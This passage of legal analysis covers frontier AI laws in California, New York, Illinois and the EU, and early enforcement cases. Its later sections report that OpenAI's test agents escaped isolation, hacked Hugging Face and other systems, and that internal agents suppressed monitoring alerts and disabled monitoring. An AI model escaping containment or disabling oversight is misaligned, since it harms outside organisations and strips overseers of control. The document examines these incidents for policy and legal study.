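The ten mandatory topics are the first protection against empty frameworks. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general therefore has a better argument that a few general sentences don't comply. But a developer can still describe a weak safeguard in detail. A New York bill would address this by requiring the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's *S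 10456* (2026). The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026.

The Illinois audits will be of limited help, because an auditor can check whether a company tested a model before release but not whether it "considered appropriate safeguards" in any meaningful sense. If the company's framework is vague, the auditor would probably have to report substantial compliance. The auditor must also assess internal controls, and could criticize a commitment as too loose for staff to apply consistently. The company would have to publish that criticism unless it could justify redacting it.

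The duty to explain changes makes it harder for a company to replace a precise promise with a vague one unnoticed. It doesn't improve a framework that was vague from the start, and it depends on honest explanations. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, it included a list of changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on that list because it was incomplete. If a developer left a weakened commitment out of such a list today, an attorney general could argue that the explanation was misleading.

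The transparency report that developers must publish with each new model may be a better protection. A large developer has to summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. These are mostly specific facts, which the ban on misleading statements covers well. A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" protects a company from having to do more, but the company must still summarize the tests it ran and can owe a penalty if it misrepresents them.

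OpenAI's revisions show that frameworks were vague before any state could penalize a company for breaking one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the April 2025 version's standard for high-risk models "super vague". That version also moved persuasion risks out of the framework and into other policies. It did make some commitments clearer, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a simpler system with two capability levels, each tied to specific commitments. But it also lists long-range autonomy among the areas where OpenAI was still developing its tests, and ten months later the company's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on that unfinished measurement.

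After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's position became stricter in at least one respect. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules after a security incident involving its own AI agents, and that the incident fell outside the state's reporting and enforcement rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about a later model, warns that a model with advanced cyber capabilities could itself cause harm if misaligned, both during internal development and after release. The warning doesn't depend on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI calls for safeguards that quickly detect and contain such behavior. This is much closer to the Midas Project's view than to OpenAI's position in February, but the company changed its approach because of the incident, without any penalty under SB 53.

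## Can a court or regulator stop a model from being deployed?

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but no agency in California, New York or Illinois can do that under the frontier acts. An attorney general who wants to stop a frontier model must ask a judge and rely mostly on general laws that are much older than AI. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have made this easier.

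### What legislators proposed and dropped

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In AGORA's copy of the final text, the ban also covered the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

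A June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was more explicit. It allowed a judge to order a developer to shut a model down completely, or to delete it along with its weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. But the judge could grant an injunction only in response to death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Legislators later dropped that condition for injunctions and applied it to the largest penalties instead, so a court could have used the final bill to block a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

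New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except to develop or evaluate it. The attorney general could seek an injunction against any violation, even if no harm had occurred.

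Governor Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025 and its replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after becoming law, so New York nominally banned unreasonably dangerous models for eight days. No known case was brought under the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the replacement swapped much of the original text for California's. This is probably why the ban and the injunction clause were dropped, since California's SB 53 has neither.

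| Text | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Can the attorney general seek an injunction under it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Yes | Yes, after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No express power |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | No | No express power |
| Illinois Act | No | No express power |

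The penalty section of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amended the RAISE Act, only lets the attorney general sue "to recover a civil penalty". The penalty section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* is similar. Some summaries get New York's law wrong, including Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, which lists injunctive relief among the remedies in the amended act.

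A developer could argue that legislators left injunctions out on purpose, because California's legislators did include them in the AI Transparency Act. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, which is part of that act, allows them against some businesses that license an AI generator from its maker. If such a business disables the generator's ability to mark its output, the maker must revoke the license, and a court can order the business to stop using the generator.

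None of the three acts requires a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. This matters more than the lack of an injunction clause, because a judge normally orders a company to obey an existing legal duty. The closest substitute for such a duty is the developer's own framework, but an order to follow it would block a release only if the company has made a firm promise, such as not to release a model without working safeguards against biological misuse.

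### Registration in Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York have one rule that can make it illegal to operate a model. From the start of 2027, both states require a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file, and to pay its share of the program's costs, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. Because the rule covers development, a large frontier developer that trains a frontier model in New York needs a statement even if it never releases the model.

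The statement identifies the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and most such companies have no owner that large. Neither act requires the statement to include anything about the safety of the company's models.

Gluck calls New York's version a "registration-style" program, which describes it better than "license" does. A licensing authority checks that an applicant meets a standard, and it can usually refuse, suspend or revoke the license. The agencies in Illinois and New York have no express power to do any of this on the ground that a model is dangerous. They can decide what information the statement must contain, so an ambitious agency might require test results and treat a statement without them as incomplete. But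 it would struggle to reject a company because the results were bad, since neither legislature provided a standard for judging them.

The stated penalty for operating without filing a statement is $1,000 a day, but New York's attorney general may have a stronger option. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the office ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. The office could use this power against an unregistered developer, which could end the case by filing the form. The registration requirement is therefore most useful against a company that refuses to identify itself, and it does not stop a registered company from releasing a dangerous model.

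The Illinois General Assembly gave the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so a city such as Chicago could not create its own licensing system.

### What a California court can order

All three acts preserve remedies under other laws. The most useful in California is the UCL, which lets a court enjoin anyone who engages, has engaged or "proposes to engage" in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state can therefore sue before a model is released. The court can issue any order needed to prevent the practice, and can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of property or operations. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also bring these cases.

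The state would argue that violating SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The developer would reply that SB 53 has its own remedy, a penalty that only the attorney general can seek. The state has the better argument, because UCL remedies add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and SB 53 has no such provision.

A court's order has to fit the violation. If a company skipped a test that its framework requires before release, a judge could reasonably bar the release until the company runs the test. If the company ran the test but lied about it, the judge would more naturally order it to correct the lie. Taking the model off the market would be much harder to justify unless the lie concealed a danger to users.

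A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as health or safety. A court can order whoever caused the nuisance to remove it. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. California is using both public nuisance law and the UCL in its pending case against OpenAI.

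Nuisance law works better against a harm that is already happening than against a catastrophe that might happen. Courts will act against a future nuisance, but generally only if the harm is likely. A 2% chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic would be a very good reason not to release it, but a judge could refuse the injunction because the harm is improbable.

### Getting an order before trial

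A trial can take years, so the state would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. California judges normally consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. The California Supreme Court gave government plaintiffs an advantage in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

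The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The judge must then compare the actual harm on each side. A developer facing having to withdraw its main product could show enormous losses, so the state would need real evidence of danger. The developer might also argue that the presumption shouldn't apply because SB 53 doesn't provide for injunctions. The UCL does provide for them, which gives the state another reason to sue under it.

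California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how an injunction can work against a large technology company. In May 2020, the attorney general and three city attorneys sued the companies under the UCL and a labor law with its own injunction clause, for treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August. The companies warned that they would have to suspend service in California, and ten days after the ruling an appeal court put the order on hold. The appeal court upheld the injunction in October, but in November, before the order had changed how the companies operated, voters approved a ballot measure that exempted them.

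In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two. The hearing on a preliminary injunction must normally follow within 15 days, or 22 if there is a good reason for delay. The attorney general could therefore stop a release quickly if the evidence was ready.

In California, whether an injunction stays in force during an appeal can also depend on whether the model has already been released. An appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to change the existing situation, but not one that only preserves it. An order not to release a new model would therefore stay in force. If the model is already on the market, the developer would argue that an order to withdraw it changes the situation, so the appeal suspends it.

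SB 53 gives the state little warning before a model is deployed. A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the state may not see the report until the model is released. The periodic summaries of risk from internal use might reveal a problem earlier, but they go to the Office of Emergency Services, not the attorney general. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to rely on a whistleblower or on a company announcing its plans in advance.

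California's fines for disobeying an injunction are small, at up to $1,000 for each act of contempt. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, counted daily if the violation continues. A developer that kept a banned model online for a year could owe about $2.2 million under that clause, which might be less than the model earns in a day. Jail is the more serious threat, because a judge can imprison a person who is able to obey an order but refuses, and hold them until they comply.

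The general laws in the other two states are less tested for this purpose. New York's section 63(12) covers illegal as well as fraudulent conduct, so it could support an order to follow a framework. The Illinois Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general seek injunctions against deceptive and unfair practices, so it fits a misleading safety claim better than a skipped test.

### The Commission's powers over models

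The AI Act provides for several steps that usually come before the European Commission restricts or withdraws a model.

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the board of national representatives. It can use independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
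3. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office can invite the provider to discuss the problem before any of the formal steps. A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

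An independent scientific panel can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. This gives the Commission a source of warnings other than the company and its staff.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably require a recall to be proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would do, because it would be strange if the Commission needed less evidence to remove a model than to have it fixed.

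Neither power expressly depends on the provider having broken a rule, so the Commission could act against a company that had fully complied with the Act and still produced a dangerous model. Interim measures are the exception, because they require an initial finding of infringement. American attorneys general would find it very difficult to act against a compliant company without using nuisance law.

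The drafting has some gaps. The clause on making a provider comply covers the basic duties for all general-purpose models and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative, but not the article on systemic risk. If a provider fails to assess its model's systemic risks, the Commission therefore has to use one of the other two powers. The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, where withdrawal means preventing further supply and recall includes disabling the product for businesses that already use it. The same definitions would make sense for models, but a provider could dispute exactly what it has to switch off.

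Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" any of these measures. In practice these requests are orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, but it has no power to switch off the servers itself.

### National powers over AI systems

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can remove an AI system, such as a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, from their own markets. An authority evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days.

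If the company does not do enough to fix the problem, the authority must take provisional measures itself, such as prohibiting the system on the national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months (30 days for banned AI practices), the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate action too. One country's decision can therefore remove a system from the whole EU. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

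Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. If a company ignores orders and nothing else can eliminate a serious risk, authorities can use EU product safety law to have internet companies restrict access to a website.

The AI Office now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so a national authority couldn't normally use Article 79 against ChatGPT, but it could use it against a small company's recruitment tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

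A national regulator has already taken ChatGPT offline under data protection law rather than an AI safety law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, objecting to the company's legal basis for using personal data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and asking users to confirm their age. The authority acted quickly partly because data protection law let it issue the order before hearing OpenAI's full answer.

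### Speed, proof and internal use

| | California court, under the UCL | Commission, under Article 93 | National authority, under Article 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Temporary order in a day or two | Interim measures in urgent cases | Company must act within 15 working days of a finding |
| What the enforcer must show | A probable violation, and that the public would suffer more than the company | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | A risk and a breach of the Act |
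| Judge's approval needed first | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Models used only inside a company | Yes, if the company breaks its framework | Mostly not | Yes, if the company uses a finished system in the EU |

In principle, a California judge can act at least as fast as the Commission, but the preparation differs. The attorney general needs evidence that will persuade a judge who may never have handled a case about AI testing, while the company has excellent lawyers and nearly all the data. The Commission can collect its own evidence by testing the model and can question the company about the results.

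A provider that challenges the Commission's measure must obey it in the meantime unless the EU's General Court suspends it, whereas in California the state must win in court before the company has to do anything. To get a suspension, the provider must show that it has a reasonable case and would suffer serious, irreparable harm before the ruling. Lost revenue rarely counts, because it can be compensated later. EU judges also tend to accept a regulator's technical assessment unless it contains a clear error.

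California has the stronger position on models that a company uses only internally. A developer's most capable model may be used inside the company for months before release, and it can escape the developer's control without ever having been on sale. All three state acts define "deploy" as only making a model available to others, but each requires the framework to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If a developer has promised to monitor its internal models and doesn't, a judge could order it to stop using them until the monitoring works.

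The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that its provider uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exclusion might not cover a provider that used an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot, but nobody has tested that argument. The Commission should at least know that the model exists, because providers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends.

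### What an order cannot do

A court or regulator cannot recall weights that a developer has published, because anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them and run the model without the developer's help. SB 1047's sponsors accepted this, and the bill's final text limited a "full shutdown" to models and modified versions that the developer controlled.

An injunction issued after an open model's release can make the developer stop hosting the files and stop releasing improved versions, and businesses may avoid a model that a court has found dangerous. But people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies, so only an order issued before release can reliably prevent catastrophic misuse. Customers use a closed model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can cut off access within minutes.

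Switching off a model that people depend on may also be dangerous. A hospital may use it to summarize records, or a bank to detect fraud. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would make this argument in court, as Uber and Lyft did.

An order doesn't have to take a model offline entirely. It could block one dangerous capability, stop new customers from signing up, or require the company to go back to an earlier version. OpenAI voluntarily went back to an earlier version of ChatGPT in April 2025, a few days after releasing an update that had made it excessively flattering. Italy's experience also suggests that users adapt when a model is taken offline. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian software developers' output on the code-sharing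 site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after ChatGPT went offline, then recovered. Businesses rely on AI far more heavily now, so a similar order would probably be more disruptive today.

The same study also found a rapid increase in the use of tools that hide a user's location, which suggests that the recovery happened because many Italians got around the block. This is a general problem with orders that apply only in one territory. The Florida Attorney General wants a court to stop OpenAI's alleged practices "in the State of Florida". An order like that can protect Floridians from a harmful product, but not from a model that helps someone in another state build a weapon, or one that escapes from a data center in Texas.

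EU measures have the same weakness, because withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop its provider from training it in the United States or selling it in Asia. Losing so many customers might persuade a company to fix the model for everyone, since maintaining a separate European version is expensive. But a company competing closely with others might prefer to leave the EU for a few months. California's courts can act more directly because several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so a judge there can give orders to the people who decide what to train. An order about conduct in other states would raise constitutional objections, however.

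Developers replace their models every few months, so an order that names one model may soon be pointless. The developer could retrain the banned model slightly and release it under a new name. A careful judge would define the banned model by its dangerous capability and include modified versions, but a broad definition could also catch harmless models. The European Commission can revise its measures more easily than a court can rewrite an injunction.

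### Approval before release

Two proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with more power to block dangerous models than any state now has. The news publication Transformer describes both in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither was law in early December 2026.

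Under the UCL, a model stays available while the state prepares its case, and under Article 93 it stays available until the Commission acts. The MONITOR Act would instead require government approval first, so any delay would keep the model off the market. That would solve the problem of open weights, since the regulator would decide before anyone could download them. Attorneys general would also not have to discover a dangerous release in advance.

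An approval rule delays every covered model, including the safe ones. A regulator will be blamed if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost when it delays a useful one, so it has a reason to be too cautious. It would also need enough skilled staff to test each model quickly. And since tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, approval might give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. These are good reasons to limit the rule to a few of the most capable models and give the regulator a deadline, but weaker reasons to deny it the power to block a release, because a regulator that can act only afterwards relies on the same unreliable tests.

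The SAFE AI Act would do more to regulate companies' internal use of models. Evaluators inside a company could see a model during training, and limits on capability growth could apply to training too. Neither a state injunction based on a company's own framework nor a European market withdrawal is designed to regulate training in these ways. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could train several new generations of models in that time.

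## What has happened in the first enforcement actions?

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under a frontier AI law as of early December 2026. Only California, of the three states, has penalties in force, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced a case seeking them. He has sued OpenAI under older laws over incidents in which the company's AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.

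| Action | Date | Legal basis | What the enforcer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 1, 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Penalties, injunction, damages, surrender of profits |
| EU AI Office's first formal requests | August 24, 2026 | AI Act | Information from model providers |
| Advocacy groups v. five developers | November 2026 | UCL | Injunction |
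| California v. OpenAI | November 16, 2026 | UCL, public nuisance | Penalties, injunction, abatement, restitution, surrender of profits |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents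 accessed five customers' datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI doesn't dispute the basic facts. It acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The lawsuit is about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether it told the truth about its safeguards.

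### From subpoena to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On the day of the subpoena, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He sued OpenAI 47 days later, less than four months after the company announced the attack.

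That is quick for a state case against a large company, and if the state's account is right, OpenAI's response to the investigation may be one reason. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

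A California attorney general who gets an inadequate answer to a subpoena has to ask a judge to compel a better one. SB 53 contains no penalty for refusing to cooperate with an investigator. The state could also sue OpenAI, which would let its lawyers demand documents and question employees under oath, but OpenAI can contest those demands too, and the case could take years. The European Commission has stronger formal powers because it can fine a model provider just for giving an incomplete answer.

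### What California alleges

The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and behave deceptively, yet during testing it deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

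Testers often need a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests, because a model that refuses to hack anything will do badly on a hacking test, however capable it is. Removing safeguards for a test is therefore not reckless in itself. But the model then has fewer restraints, so isolating the test environment and monitoring the test become much more important. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its isolation and monitoring were inadequate and continued anyway, because it put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

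The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it ran these tests in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company had not followed its own internal policies. He also cites later evidence. As Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

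The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. The complaint describes attacks on databases of widely used code, reference websites, and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

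The figure of 80 doesn't show how serious the incidents were. An agent that gets past a website's paywall and one that takes over a server might each count as one loss of control. Bonta has the total but says he has few of the details. If most of the undisclosed incidents turn out to be trivial, OpenAI will have a reasonable explanation for not announcing them, but it will still have to explain why it didn't describe them to the investigators.

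NPR also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If OpenAI did this to staff responsible for managing critical safety risks, it may have broken SB 53's whistleblower rules. The state can't collect an SB 53 penalty for that, but the employees could sue.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which Pusateri says that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

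The claim about other labs is at least partly right. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, which matters when a judge decides whether a practice was unfair or unreasonably interfered with the public. But courts don't treat common practice as a complete excuse, because a whole industry can be careless. And if OpenAI told customers that its test environment was secure when it knew otherwise, the same security problem at other companies would be no defence to the deception claim.

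Some of the state's evidence in the suit comes from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily, so a cautious lawyer might now advise other labs to publish less. Bonta would no doubt answer that he sued partly because OpenAI had disclosed too little. Both points are fair. The suit is most likely to discourage publishing where disclosure is voluntary, because a company has less reason to fear publishing what the law already requires it and its competitors to report.

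### Why the suit doesn't rest on SB 53's penalties

The complaint's caption cites two laws, the UCL and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, on abating public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction names SB 53, and the reports by the Associated Press, NPR and Xinhua don't mention it. The state could still use an SB 53 violation to support its UCL claim, but the maximum penalty would then be $2,500 per violation, not $1 million.

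None of those reports includes Bonta's reason for the choice, but his earlier statements show that he considered the older law suitable. In guidance published before SB 53 existed, he described the UCL as covering "new, creative, and cutting-edge" misconduct as well as familiar frauds, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). He made a similar argument when he announced the suit, comparing AI to cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The Next Web had also reported before the suit that the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting and enforcement rules.

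SB 53's definitions probably explain that last point. Under the act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposes five datasets doesn't qualify. Deception to get around monitoring can qualify even if no one is hurt. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI might fit that category, since they were doing real work, not being tested. The state would need to know exactly what the agents did, which is the kind of detail it accuses OpenAI of withholding.

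Two of SB 53's other violations fit the allegations better:

- **Breaking the framework.** The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This would violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of the company's published framework, which many internal rules are not.
- **Misleading statements.** A false assurance about secure testing could be a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI would reply that it was talking about ordinary security, or that it honestly and reasonably believed what it said.

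One violation of each kind would carry a maximum penalty of $2 million. That is five times the $400,000 the UCL allows if the state counts 80 incidents once for each defendant, so money is unlikely to explain the choice. The power to get court orders is a better explanation, because SB 53 doesn't expressly let the state seek an injunction over unsafe testing, while the UCL and nuisance law do. But this is also an inference, and it doesn't explain why Bonta didn't ask for both the orders and SB 53's penalties. He may not have had enough evidence for the penalties, or may have preferred not to fight over SB 53's untested definitions in a case he could bring without them.

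He could still add an SB 53 claim as evidence emerges. If California's default one-year limit for penalty suits applies, he would have until about July 2027 to sue over a violation committed in July 2026. The Midas Project has made a second SB 53 allegation, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for newer models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

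### How much money is at stake

The caption lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", and Xinhua specifies restitution and the surrender of profits. Some news reports instead describe the state as seeking damages, which would depend on how much Hugging Face and other victims lost.

The state is suing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, and wants up to $2,500 from each for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The last row of this table uses an invented number of customers.

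| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian customer whom OpenAI misled about safety | 100,000 | $500 million |

Counting incidents is the simplest method, and it produces a tiny penalty for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court found that the Foundation had no part in the testing, the total would fall to $200,000. Counting agents would be novel and hard to justify, because one company decision can launch any number of them. Only the deception claim could realistically produce a large penalty. California courts have often counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading message, but the state would have to prove how many customers saw OpenAI's assurances about testing. Most ChatGPT users have probably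 never read anything about how the company isolates its experimental models.

The California Attorney General's Office regards some penalty as compulsory once it proves a violation. In another case, *People v. Hyundai*, it describes UCL penalties as "mandatory" for each act of unfair competition. The judge still chooses the amount, so a finding against OpenAI on 80 incidents could in theory lead to 80 penalties of a few dollars each.

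The surrender of profits could be worth more. California courts long limited recovery under the UCL mainly to restitution, meaning the return of money or property to the people who lost it. A state law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general also ask for profits a company made from a violation, even if no customer lost that money. This matters here because Hugging Face didn't pay OpenAI anything a court could order OpenAI to return.

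The profits from an unsafe test would be hard to calculate, because the experimental models weren't on sale and earned nothing at the time. The state might claim the money OpenAI saved by not building better isolation, which would be fairly easy to estimate but probably modest. Or it might claim part of the income from products OpenAI later developed using what it learned from the test. That sum could be very large, but OpenAI would argue that it would have earned most of that income with safer tests too.

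### What a court could order OpenAI to do

*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices. An order could, for example, require OpenAI to isolate dangerous tests properly, have people watch them, stop a test when an agent escapes, and report each escape to the state. These rules would govern how a company develops models before it sells them, a stage that the EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate.

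The nuisance claim suits that kind of order. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Courts apply much the same reasoning when a factory profits while its fumes harm the neighboring town, so a judge can order the factory to clean up. OpenAI would answer that a few break-ins, most of them at separate organizations, don't interfere with a right shared by the whole public. The state can point to the number of incidents and to the fact that almost any computer connected to the internet could be next. But the more it relies on future attacks on power grids and hospitals, the more it has to prove that they are likely and not just possible.

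OpenAI's best argument against an injunction may be that it has already made the changes. In August it said publicly that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California courts usually want some reason to think that a violation will continue or happen again before they issue an injunction. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring could hurt the company here, because it suggests that the problem had not gone away. Even if the improvements are real, the state has a good reason to want them in an order, because OpenAI can drop a voluntary safeguard at any time but could be held in contempt for dropping one that a court has ordered.

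As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled on any of these claims.

### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

Four advocacy groups also sued in San Francisco in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX AI business as defendants. The other plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The four groups' legal team includes Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

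The groups argue that the five companies are knowingly building systems they can't control and have no realistic plan for preventing harm. They cite the Hugging Face attack and several smaller incidents, including one in which an AI agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings as evidence that the danger is real and that the companies understand it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic warned in the documents for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders.

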